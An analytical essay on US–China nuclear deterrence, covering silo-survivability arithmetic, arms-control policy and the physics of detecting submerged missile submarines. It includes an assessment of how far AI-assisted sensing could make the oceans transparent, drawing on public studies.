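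### The half hour of flight

All these figures assume that the United States does nothing during the half hour the warheads are in flight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* notes that US crews can fire their missiles within minutes of a presidential decision. A president with submarines safely at sea would have good reason to wait, but Chinese planners could not count on that. Depending on the president's decision, China might face retaliation from 43 surviving US missiles or from all 400.

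China might try to reduce the warning the United States would have of an attack. In July 2021 it tested a rocket that carried a glider most of the way around the world before releasing it. The Pentagon reported that the weapon flew about 40,000 kilometres and came close to hitting its target. Kristensen and colleagues write that, in theory, such a weapon could stay in orbit and release its payload with little time for detection. A few of them might hit command posts or bombers on the runway with very little warning.

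This would not solve the problem of the silos, however. If the gliders struck first, their explosions would confirm the attack while the intercontinental missiles were still in the air. If China timed all the weapons to land together, US satellites would detect the intercontinental launches about half an hour before impact. To avoid both problems, China would have to use gliders against the silos too. That would take hundreds of gliders, and there is no sign that China is building such a force.

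### The submarines at sea

The silo formula requires a known aim point, and a submarine on patrol has none. China could in principle fire blindly at the ocean. If each warhead sank any submarine within five kilometres, an assumption that favours China, one warhead would cover about 79 square kilometres and 1,000 would cover about 79,000. The Pacific has an area of about 165 million square kilometres, so the attack would cover about 0.05 percent of it. If China somehow knew which tenth of the ocean held the submarines, the attack would cover about 0.5 percent of that tenth.

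More warheads would not threaten US submarines unless China could also find them. If it could follow every boat closely, a few dozen weapons, not necessarily nuclear, would be enough to destroy them all. Forecasts of 1,000 or 1,500 Chinese warheads, or even of parity, are therefore a poor guide to whether China could escape retaliation.

### What the new silos do for China

By the same arithmetic, the new silos do help more of China's missiles survive a US attack. When the present construction is complete, China will have 368 silos for intercontinental missiles, including the older type. A US attack with two warheads on each silo would use 736 warheads and, on the assumptions used above, leave about 40 missiles if every silo were full. The same kind of attack on the 18 silos China had before would have used 36 warheads and left two missiles.

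US warheads may well be more accurate than the example assumes. With a lethal radius three times the CEP, only about eight of the 368 missiles would survive. Those eight could still destroy eight American cities if missile defences did not stop them. The calculation also leaves out China's submarines and its hundred or more missile trucks, and assumes that China does not launch on warning.

Even empty silos help China. If only 100 of the 320 desert silos held missiles and the United States did not know which ones, it would have to use 640 warheads to attack all of them, and about 11 missiles would survive under the original assumptions. Bolt's *Strategic stability in a new era* raises the possibility that China intends a shell game of this kind, though it is equally possible that China has not finished filling the silos.

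The United States has enough warheads for such an attack, but too few of them are ready and within range of the targets. The submarines on hard alert carry 360 to 450 warheads. An attack with 736 warheads from submarines alone would use three-quarters of all those now deployed on submarines. To prepare it, the United States would have to bring many more submarines within range, which China might notice. The attack would also leave far fewer warheads available against Russia.

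Even before the buildup, China could probably have retaliated with missiles from launchers hidden in its mountain tunnels. But a US president told that two or three missiles might get through, and that missile defences might stop those, would have faced a different decision from one told to expect dozens. The buildup is moving the two countries toward *mutual vulnerability*, in which neither can strike first without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Russia and the United States have been in that position for more than half a century.

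A larger Chinese arsenal could make a crisis somewhat safer. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders with a larger force may worry less about losing it and be less likely to overreact. But Bolt, a political scientist at the US Air Force Academy, thinks that uncertainty about China's purpose is destabilizing and that each government tends to read the other's efforts to protect itself as preparation for attack. A secure Chinese second-strike capability would not reduce America's ability to retaliate, but it could affect how much risk either side would take over Taiwan.

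### Deterring Russia and China together

The case for more US weapons rests mainly on the threat from China and Russia combined. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026), Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and a stockpile of 4,400. With China's 620, the combined stockpile exceeds the American one by about 1,300. If China reaches 1,000 warheads and nothing else changes, the gap will be 1,700.

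In its 2023 report, the Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress set up, argued that the planned modernization would not be enough against two nuclear peers. It also argued that US forces should allow for the possibility that Russia and China would act together, or that one would exploit a US war with the other. According to Kristensen and colleagues, its main recommendations were that the government should prepare to deploy more warheads, put several on each land-based missile, and expand production of bombers, cruise missiles, submarines and warheads. The report was not official policy, but advocates of a larger arsenal have made much use of it, helped by the fact that both parties had appointed the commission's members.

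Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter, US-based specialists in nuclear strategy, argued the opposite in *Foreign Affairs* the same year. They wrote that the existing US arsenal could deter both countries because enough of it would survive to devastate both. They attributed the demand for more weapons largely to the aim of destroying enemy nuclear forces, an aim they thought the United States should give up.

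That aim is known as *damage limitation*, which means hitting an opponent's nuclear weapons so that fewer of them can hit the United States. At two warheads per silo, targeting China's 350 new silos would require 700 more US warheads, equal to over 40 percent of the strategic warheads now deployed. A policy of retaliating against a fixed list of other targets, such as military bases, arms factories and government centres, would not require more warheads, because new silos do not add to those targets. Kristensen and colleagues expect the silos to have a significant effect on US war plans, but note that planners need not threaten all of them at once.

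The existing force looks sufficient for retaliation alone. If Russia joined China's attack and the two put four warheads on every US silo, about five silo missiles would survive, along with some 720 warheads at sea. Divided equally, that would be about 360 warheads for each country. If the United States had already used 300 in a war with China, it would still have more than 400 for Russia. A president might want more choice of targets than this allows, but it is hard to believe that either government would accept being hit by 360 warheads.

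The commission's case is stronger on protecting allies. The United States promises to defend countries such as Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they may doubt that it would do so once China could certainly destroy American cities in reply. Damage limitation was one answer to that doubt, but based on the calculation for the Chinese silos, it seems to be failing, because 736 warheads would not make the United States safe and China can add silos or trucks in response. Acton, writing with Panda (2026) in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, expects the power of the US arsenal to erode "no matter what", above all in the credibility of its promises to allies.

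Some of the commission's remedies do not address the worry that too little would survive a joint attack. Extra warheads in silos, for example, are useful mainly for striking first or launching on warning. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, Balzer (2026) nevertheless argued in October that the Trump administration would be right to load more of them. Balzer also suggested that how adversaries assess multiple-warhead missiles might be another reason to do so.

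### What US policy has done

The Biden administration moved only part of the way toward the commission's position. Its March 2024 guidance told the armed forces to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, which had in practice been the plan for years. It did not require them to achieve all their war aims against Russia and China at the same time, a more demanding standard that would be harder to meet with the present number of warheads.

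The Trump administration began a nuclear strategy review in 2026 under Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), which cites NBC News, Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation without necessarily dropping it. He also wants more "credible" options for using nuclear weapons in a regional war because, he said in August, a regional nuclear conflict is a greater danger than a surprise mass strike (Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026)).

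The Arms Control Association argues that if the review abandons damage limitation, the United States will have no plausible reason to enlarge its arsenal in response to China's. That follows for strategic forces, provided that enough submarines stay at sea, but not necessarily for regional weapons, on which Colby and the association disagree. The Navy is acquiring a nuclear cruise missile for possible use in a war with China, and it may be ready around the end of the decade. The association opposes adding such weapons because it thinks they make nuclear war more likely, and it notes that the United States already has low-yield bombs and low-yield warheads on submarine missiles.

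No new limits have replaced New START since it expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement gave no steps toward cutting or capping weapons, but Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that doing so was "a hard thing" for him. Nearly all of the 2,000 could come from the 1,930 US warheads in storage, which would leave the number at sea unchanged.

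## How submerged submarines are detected, and what AI adds

China cannot target submarines whose positions it does not know, however many warheads it builds. A submerged submarine makes some noise, slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and stirs the water it moves through, and a sensor could in principle detect any of these effects. But they all fade with distance, and the ocean is full of similar disturbances from other sources. AI can extract more information from the signals that reach a sensor, but it cannot make those signals travel further through the water.

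### Why navies listen for submarines

Radar can find an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away because radio waves pass through air with little loss. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives small currents and quickly loses its energy as heat. Light gets further, especially blue and green light, but the water absorbs some of it and scatters much of the rest. According to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, electromagnetic waves, including radar and light, penetrate seawater to depths from a few centimetres to 100 metres. Sound is a pressure wave, which water carries well, so it can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands.

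Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second, but its speed varies by a few percent with temperature, salinity and pressure, and it bends toward water where it travels more slowly. In much of the deep ocean, sound is slowest at a middle depth, because the water above is warmer and the water below is under more pressure. Sound near that depth keeps bending back toward it, so it can travel very long distances without losing energy at the surface or the seabed. The centre of this "deep sound channel" lies at roughly 600 to 1,200 metres in the middle latitudes, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The US Navy positioned the hydrophones (underwater microphones) of SOSUS, its Cold War listening network, to use this channel.

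This bending also creates shadow zones, where a submarine can hide because very little sound enters. On a summer afternoon, the sun can warm the surface water enough to bend a ship's sonar beam downward, so that it passes beneath a shallow submarine some distance away. A sonar's range therefore depends on the place, the season and the time of day.

### Passive sonar

Passive sonar uses hydrophones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing over its hull, without sending out any sound itself. The hydrophones may be on another submarine, a ship, the seabed or a floating buoy. The most useful sounds are between 5 and 500 hertz, because low frequencies travel furthest. Pumps and turbines running at a steady speed produce steady tones, which are easier to pick out than a general rumble. In 2018 the Japanese navy detected such tones from a Chinese Type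 093A attack submarine near the Senkaku Islands, as Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal recount in *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI.

The passive sonar equation gives the condition for a detection:

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

All six terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 decibels multiplies sound intensity by ten and adding 6 multiplies it by about four. The values in the table are invented to show how the equation works.

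| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | Loudness of the submarine, measured one metre away | 110 |
| TL, transmission loss | Weakening of the sound on its way to the sonar | 60 |
| NL, noise level | Background noise at the sonar | 70 |
| AG, array gain | Improvement from using many hydrophones to listen in one direction | 20 |
| PG, processing gain | Improvement from analysing the signal | 10 |
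| DT, detection threshold | Margin over the noise needed for acceptable rates of misses and false alarms | 10 |

In the simplest case, called spherical spreading, sound moves outward equally in every direction. Each time the distance doubles, the same energy covers four times the area, so the sound becomes 6 decibels weaker. The transmission loss is 20 log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres. In the example, the sonar can detect the submarine with a loss of up to 60 decibels, so its maximum range is 1,000 metres.

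If better software raises the processing gain from 10 to 16 decibels, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 66 decibels and its range doubles to 2,000 metres. It then covers four times the area, so a navy could search the same water with a quarter as many sonars. But if engineers make the submarine 6 decibels quieter, the source level falls to 104 decibels and the range returns to 1,000 metres. Extending the range from 1 kilometre to 100 would take another 40 decibels of gain, enough to detect a sound 10,000 times weaker against the same noise.

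Detection in real water can be easier or harder than this. In a sound channel, the energy spreads mostly sideways, so a gain of 6 decibels can quadruple the range, and quieting by the same amount can cut it to a quarter. Absorption by seawater and scattering at the surface make detection harder. *Climate Change and Military Power* notes that losing only a few decibels can sometimes halve the range, or reduce the chance of detection from 90 to 50 percent.

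Passive sonar can hear noisy submarines from tens or hundreds of kilometres away. By the late Cold War, the US Navy could identify individual Soviet boats by their sound. Against the quietest modern submarines, one study describes the range of passive sonar as extremely short. China's submarines are much easier to hear. By one estimate, the first boat of China's present missile-submarine class was a hundred times noisier than the quietest US boats. If that means sound intensity, the difference is 20 decibels, and the same sonar could hear the Chinese boat ten times as far away under spherical spreading. Better sonar software would therefore threaten China's submarines well before it threatened American ones, especially if the United States had it too.

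It is unclear how long quieting can keep up with better signal processing. Designers have already made most of the big improvements, including isolating machinery from the hull and reshaping propellers, and *Climate Change and Military Power* expects only marginal further gains. But it also finds almost no room to improve long-range passive detection, because the best submarines are so quiet and the ocean is getting noisier. In its simulation of the end of this century under a worst-case emissions scenario, transmission loss (the weakening of sound as it travels) rose moderately in the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea but hardly at all in the South China Sea.

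### Active sonar

An active sonar emits a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Quieter machinery does not help a submarine avoid active sonar, so active sonar generally has a longer range than passive sonar against modern submarines. However, the sound has to travel out and back, so under spherical spreading, doubling the distance weakens the echo by 12 decibels, compared with 6 for sound travelling one way to a passive sonar. A 6-decibel improvement in processing therefore extends the range of active sonar by only about 40 percent. Most active sonars also use frequencies of 1,000 to 10,000 hertz, which fade faster than the low frequencies that passive sonar relies on.

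Lower frequencies and favourable water can extend detection range considerably. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes an experimental system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that uses natural sound channels. The active version can locate man-made objects as short as 10 metres in an area 100 kilometres across, if its operators know the objects' resonant frequencies. A passive version detected diesel-electric surface ships across 200 kilometres, but missile submarines are built to be far quieter.

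Active sonar picks up echoes from fish, the seabed and the surface as well as from submarines, whose hull coatings can absorb part of the ping. It also alerts the submarine's crew, who hear the ping before the echo gets back to the searcher. At long range, they can hear pings whose echoes are too weak to be useful. They can then move away or turn the submarine to present a smaller target. Placing receivers away from the sound source would keep the crew from knowing where all the receivers were, but they would still know that someone was searching. A country planning a surprise attack could hardly use active sonar across the Pacific for weeks without alerting the US Navy.

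### Magnetic sensing

A submarine's metal hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft flying low overhead can measure the distortion with a magnetometer. The Canadian company CAE gives a range of 1,200 metres for the detector it makes for US Navy helicopters. *Climate Change and Military Power* puts the limit for such detectors at about 1,500 metres. The range is the distance from the detector to the submarine, so it includes the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth. With the helicopter at 300 metres and the submarine at 200, CAE's detector would search a strip of ocean about 2.2 kilometres wide. Navies therefore use these instruments mainly to confirm or pinpoint a submarine already found by other means.

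Quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms or electrons, might detect submarines much better than existing magnetic sensors do. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors could end the stealth that submarines have relied on for decades. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, writes that they could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away.

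A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so at twice the range it is one eighth as strong. In *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at MIT, Coy (2025) calculates that a tenfold gain in sensitivity would little more than double the range. The range of CAE's detector would increase from 1.2 kilometres to about 2.6. To reach 24 kilometres, it would have to detect a field 8,000 times weaker. Today's most sensitive magnetometers are perhaps 300 to 1,000 times more sensitive than CAE's type, which would give a range of 8 to 12 kilometres if the instrument's own noise were the only limit.

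Environmental noise reduces that further. Magnetic rocks in the seabed, ocean waves and solar activity all change the local magnetic field, and a more sensitive instrument also picks up more of these changes. CAE's detector already uses quantum effects in helium atoms, so Coy expects new designs to bring gradual improvement. One expert cited by The Strategist estimated that a superconducting array announced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2017 might have a range of six kilometres or more. The academy later removed the announcement, and no public test has confirmed the figure.

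A line of magnetometers along a coast or across a strait is more plausible than a search of the open ocean. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) says that coastal arrays could make significant areas unsafe for submarines, but it also cites an assessment that quantum technology will have little effect on missile submarines. Navies can degauss a hull, using electric coils to cancel part of its magnetic field. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) therefore looks at the field created by the moving water behind a vessel, which lasts longer and spreads further than the hull's own. A slow, deep submarine produces a much weaker wake field at the surface than a ship does.

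### Radar and lasers from above

Radar cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, but it may detect the submarine's effects on the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, a type of imaging radar that works at night and through cloud, measures how rough the water is. A passing submarine can raise small waves or disturb the boundary between layers of water below, creating faint currents that change the pattern of ripples on the surface.

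A deep, slow submarine makes almost no surface waves. Waves that keep pace with a submarine have a length of 2πU²/g, where U is its speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. They are about 68 metres long at 20 knots, but only about 4 metres at 5 knots. Short waves barely reach below the surface, so a deep submarine can hardly create them. The submarine's depth, d, multiplies the strength of these waves by e^(−gd/U²). At a depth of 50 metres, this factor is about 1 percent at 20 knots, and so small at 5 knots that no instrument could measure the waves. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly and have strong reasons to stay deep.

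The disturbances a submarine creates between water layers depend less sharply on its speed, and radar has a better chance of detecting them. However, tides and currents create similar disturbances as they run over ridges and shelves, and wind roughens the surface, which can hide what is left of the submarine's pattern. According to *Climate Change and Military Power*, the growing number of satellites could improve coverage, but they are unlikely to be able to identify such small changes correctly over large areas of ocean.

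A blue-green laser on an aircraft or satellite detects submerged objects more directly, by timing the light they reflect. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* gives a depth of 200 metres for the US Navy's airborne mine-hunting laser. That seems high, since it is twice the greatest depth that *Climate Change and Military Power* gives for electromagnetic waves in general. Greater depths are hard to reach because water weakens the light on the way down and again on the way back. If clear ocean water removes half the light every 25 metres, one part in 256 returns from a depth of 100 metres, about one part in 65,000 from 200 metres, and about one part in four billion from 400 metres. These figures exclude further losses from light that misses the submarine or scatters away. Cloud blocks the laser completely, and murky coastal water stops it at much shallower depths.

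In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), Eli Sanchez examined quantum, space-based, laser and advanced acoustic sensors and found that none would improve the detection of missile submarines. In an MIT seminar summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future, while quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection.

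### What AI can get out of the signals

Sanchez made one exception, for AI applied to passive sonar. A neural network trained on recordings from one stretch of ocean can learn its usual sounds, remove some of them and look for faint tones that persist for hours. In the sonar equation, this increases the processing gain or lowers the detection threshold. A computer can do this without tiring, while a human operator listening to dozens of channels would miss some of those tones.

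But software can only use information that is in the recording. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test detects a known signal more often than one that compares how likely the data are with the signal and without it. AI may get closer to that limit than older software, particularly in noise as irregular as the ocean's, but it cannot exceed the limit. Navies keep secret how close their best systems already are, so outsiders cannot say how many decibels of improvement are still possible.

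AI can also help to classify the sounds that sonar detects. In July 2026 the US Navy tested Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX near Hawaii, with helicopters dropping sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones that radio back the sounds they pick up. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system helped crews identify targets and, according to Lockheed, let them handle eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. When the buoys picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent the update back to the helicopter. This saves time and labour, which matters a good deal in a hunt for several submarines. Lockheed has not published figures for how far away the buoys can detect a submarine.

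Getting labeled training data is a problem for China. To train a classifier to recognize Ohio-class submarines, it needs recordings it knows are of them, and the surest way to get those is to have followed one already. A submarine also sounds different at different speeds and depths, and the Columbia class, with its electric drive, will make some of the old recordings obsolete. Chinese engineers could instead train a model on the ocean's normal sounds and have it flag anything unusual. This would not require recordings of US submarines, but much of what the model flagged would be something else.

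Artificial data can fill part of the gap. The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025) describes a Chinese team that had too few real recordings of the decoys that submarines use to confuse torpedoes. The team simulated the decoys' bubbles and turbulence, added data from a naval test range, and used two competing neural networks to generate many imitations. A similar method could imitate the sounds of US submarines, but the results would be only as accurate as the team's assumptions about machinery it had never examined.

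Combining sensors is probably the most promising use of AI, because a weak signal from one sensor may become convincing when signals from others support it. At best, four hydrophones that pick up the same faint sound, each with unrelated background noise, can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 decibels over one alone. All four must be close enough to receive some of the sound, because even good software can't extract a signal from a sensor that is out of range.

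A search that covers an ocean can produce many false alarms even if its sensors are rarely wrong. If a network of 10,000 sensors each checked for submarines 100 times a day, and 0.1 percent of those checks wrongly reported one, the network would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it also detected eight real submarines once each, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and aircraft or ships would have to check them all. Requiring a second, independent sensor with the same error rate to confirm each detection would cut the false alarms to about one a day. But if each sensor detects only half the submarines that pass it, both would detect only a quarter of them. AI can weigh the evidence better than this simple rule, which would reduce the trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines but not remove it.

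The sensors also have to share their data. Radio hardly works under water, and sound can carry only a little data. Cheap acoustic modems developed at Newcastle University have a range of about two kilometres. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, as saying that basic physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" one can communicate with an underwater drone. AI on board can help by sending only a short summary of what a sensor heard, but the summary leaves out some of the faint detail that makes recordings worth combining. Cables and surface relays avoid the problem, but cables follow fixed routes and others can see craft on the surface.

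### The "5 percent" simulation

In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* published Chen's story *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, about a paper by Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The paper, published that August in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*, describes a system that combines readings from helicopter-dropped sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of water temperature and salinity. The system estimates where a submarine is, decides where to search next, and gives the crew recommendations in plain language.

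The team tested this in computer simulations. The simulated submarine could zigzag, lie still or release decoys, and the system located and tracked it in about 95 percent of cases, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. The 5 percent in the headline is the share of simulated hunts in which the submarine escaped, and does not measure how often a real one would survive a patrol.

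Black and Kaushal point out that the simulation relied on several layers of linked active and passive sensors, and presumably on good data about the target's signature. They think it supports only the idea of an AI-assisted sensor barrier, because the reports don't show that China has built and tested the sensors, processors and underwater links it would need. They think such a barrier would work mainly in waters China already controls and in narrow passages, because so much equipment has to be in the right area beforehand. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully networked system "currently seems optimistic".

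The result does not apply to the open ocean, where a submarine must be found before it can be chased. A helicopter has a short range and needs to know roughly where to drop its buoys. If the 95 percent figure were correct wherever the sensors were in place, but they covered only 1 percent of the area in which a submarine might be, the chance of catching it would be just under 1 percent. An American missile submarine can stay thousands of kilometres from China and still have its targets in range, so it does not need to enter the waters where such a system would work best. US attack submarines trying to defend Taiwan might have to, and Black and Kaushal consider the danger to them significant.

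Simulated success rates also depend heavily on the assumptions. *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search*, another Chinese paper, trained an AI system to steer a single uncrewed boat in search of a submarine. The system succeeded in 38.85 percent of trials, compared with roughly 2 percent for the next best algorithm. The two papers set different tasks with different sensors, so their scores do not show which system is better. Chinese ocean scientists writing for colleagues are less confident than the headlines. In *Research progress and prospects of underwater target detection based on buoys*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) call underwater detection an important part of China's "transparent ocean" programme but say that accurate, efficient detection is still very difficult.

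### How soon the oceans might become transparent

Sanchez concludes that the gain from AI is evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. A few extra decibels would be an evolutionary gain. They would help a navy that already had a submarine nearly within range, and a defender could offset them with quieter boats or more distant patrols. Sanchez bases his conclusions on AI results in the unclassified literature, but navies have better recordings than they publish, and possibly better algorithms, so the real gain could be larger than he could measure.

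The most prominent study on the other side is the Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), in which Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether science and technology would make missile submarines detectable by the 2050s. They assessed broad areas of research rather than particular sensors, using Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. They found that the oceans were at least "likely", and from some perspectives "very likely", to become transparent. Accounting for progress in hiding submarines only lowered the probability of detection from very likely to likely. During the Cold War, by contrast, Western submarines became harder to detect by some orders of magnitude.

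That comparison is the strongest part of the Australian argument, because the easy ways of quieting a submarine do seem to have run out. The forecast for detection is weaker because it depends on judgments about inventions that nobody can yet describe, whereas Sanchez could check particular sensors against the physics. Also, "transparent" means that someone could detect a submarine, but an attacker would need to know where all of them are at the same moment. However, a survey of known technologies cannot rule out an unknown one, and the Columbia-class submarines should still be on patrol in the 2050s.

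Stupples expects change much sooner. Writing in *The Conversation* in 2025, he said that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. He imagines fleets of uncrewed vessels with sonar and magnetometers, satellites to direct their search, and undersea internet cables that detect sound through tiny strains in their fibres. AI would combine the results and predict where submarines were likely to go. He calls the vision technically ambitious and acknowledges that layers of temperature and salinity distort the signals.

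Some of this already exists. The US Navy's uncrewed Sea Hunter has followed a diesel-electric submarine, reportedly from 3.2 kilometres away, and The Strategist puts the price of such vessels at about $20 million, against $1 billion for a frigate. Large numbers of these cheap vessels could trail submarines once something else had found them. The rest of the forecast is less convincing. The satellites and magnetometers face the limits described above, and a cable can detect only sound that is still strong enough when it reaches the seabed. Predicting a submarine's route requires data on many past routes, which China would have only if it had already tracked the boats, and the captain can vary the route.

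Other recent assessments are closer to Sanchez's. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas "far from transparent". A Hoover Institution study suggests that underwater drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might revolutionise submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, while stealth also improves. Earlier predictions of transparent oceans have a poor record. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western strategists worried that a breakthrough would expose US missile submarines. According to The Strategist, the technology fell short, and work on it helped the Navy develop countermeasures.

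These forecasts mostly treat AI as a way to analyse data. AI might also speed up the invention of sensors, so a timetable based on past progress could be too slow. But a submarine's magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of the distance to a new magnetometer, and a new laser would still lose most of its light in the first few hundred metres of water.

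## Tracking and sinking every US missile submarine at once

Strategic anti-submarine warfare is the effort to find, track and, if ordered, destroy an opponent's missile submarines. Detecting a submarine shows only where it was at one moment. To destroy it, a navy must also identify it, keep track of it, and get a weapon to it before it moves away. To escape retaliation, China would have to do this to all of the eight to ten American missile submarines usually at sea, in two oceans, before any of them fired.

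### From a detection to a target

Most of the American submarines that a Chinese sensor might pick up are attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. In 2022 the US Navy had 50 of these and only 14 missile submarines. A sound the sensor picks up might also come from a decoy, or from no submarine at all. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes how a navy sorts through such detections. Each sensor report gives a time, an estimated position and an area of uncertainty around it. A computer joins reports that could come from one moving submarine into a track, and the area of uncertainty grows until the next report arrives. The computer can also join false alarms into false tracks, which look just like real ones.

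AI could do this sorting faster, but Stefanick, an undersea warfare specialist at Brookings, points out that a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. An AI system that reduced the number of false alarms would help, but a better tracking program working from the same reports would still face this limit.

Positions also go out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots, about 9.3 kilometres per hour, can be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², where v is its speed and t is the time since its last reported position. The table uses the same assumption as before, which favours China, that one nuclear warhead sinks any submarine within five kilometres.

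| Time since last position | Area the boat may be in (km²) | Warheads to cover it | Warheads for eight boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 67 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 hours | 1,080 | 14 | about 110 |
| 6 hours | 9,700 | 124 | about 990 |
| 12 hours | 39,000 | 494 | about 3,950 |

The true numbers would be higher, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps and a submarine's last known position is never exact. Even on these figures, China's entire stockpile of about 620 warheads would be enough only if every submarine's position was less than five hours old.

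A missile from China would take about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese planners would need nearly live positions for all the boats. If the crews learned of the launch and ran at 20 knots, each boat could be anywhere in 1,080 square kilometres when the warheads landed. Running would make the boats noisy, but the noise would hardly matter by then. A patrol aircraft flying at 600 kilometres per hour would need ten hours to reach a boat 6,000 kilometres away, and would then have about 27,000 square kilometres to search.

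A submarine already following its target avoids most of this, because a 50-knot torpedo covers five kilometres in a little over three minutes. China therefore needs either sensors that can track the boats almost continuously from a distance, or something following close behind each one.

### What China is building

China's main plan for watching the sea is called "Transparent Ocean". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described it in February 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, it has five layers:

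- observatories and listening arrays on the seabed, joined by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
- an AI system to combine all the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain".

Published accounts of the network mostly describe work at universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Horowitz concludes that the network is still in the research and prototype stage. He also thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult.

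Graham and Singer are more alarmed in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. They point to an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok in which Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and the tracks of ships and aircraft in real time. They call it an early demonstration of an automated network that China plans to spread across several seas and oceans. But sharing a track is far easier than obtaining one on a quiet submarine, and the exercise took place near a major Russian naval base.

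China already has some of the equipment in service. In a written statement to the same commission, Erickson (2026) counts seven Dongjian-class surveillance ships launched since 2017 to listen for submarines. China also has the KQ-200 patrol aircraft and is laying hydrophones on the seabed along the approaches that foreign submarines would probably use. Its maritime militia, a part-time force that includes some marine scientists, helps place and monitor sensors.

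In the autumn of 2025, China was testing two new underwater drone designs in the South China Sea, each about 40 metres long. They have a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres and a claimed speed of 37 kilometres per hour. The largest American underwater drone, the Orca, is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 kilometres. Horowitz says the United States has no comparable programme, but cautions that nobody outside China knows whether the drones perform as claimed.

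The drones almost certainly cannot reach their full range at top speed. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy, whose work Stefanick cites, calculated that a smaller drone with a new power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres per hour, or 2,780 kilometres at about half that speed.

### Inside and beyond the first island chain

Most of this effort concerns the waters inside the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo that encloses China's near seas. Erickson says China is building layers of sensors there that could increasingly challenge US submarines. Beyond the chain, he finds China's abilities "significantly more limited". It has fewer sensors and patrol aircraft there, and it would struggle to supply its forces so far from home. Chinese naval experts also think China is well behind the US Navy at forecasting ocean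 conditions, which is a particular handicap in distant waters.

China has little need for such reach in a war over Taiwan. It would have to find, or at least make less effective, a limited number of US attack submarines in a few important places. Erickson calls this a "home game" for China and an "away game" for the United States.

He does not expect any of China's new sensors to shift the undersea balance in the near term, though he expects China to get substantially better at hunting submarines. Horowitz thinks China could take the lead in fielding new undersea equipment over the next 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity than the United States and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems.

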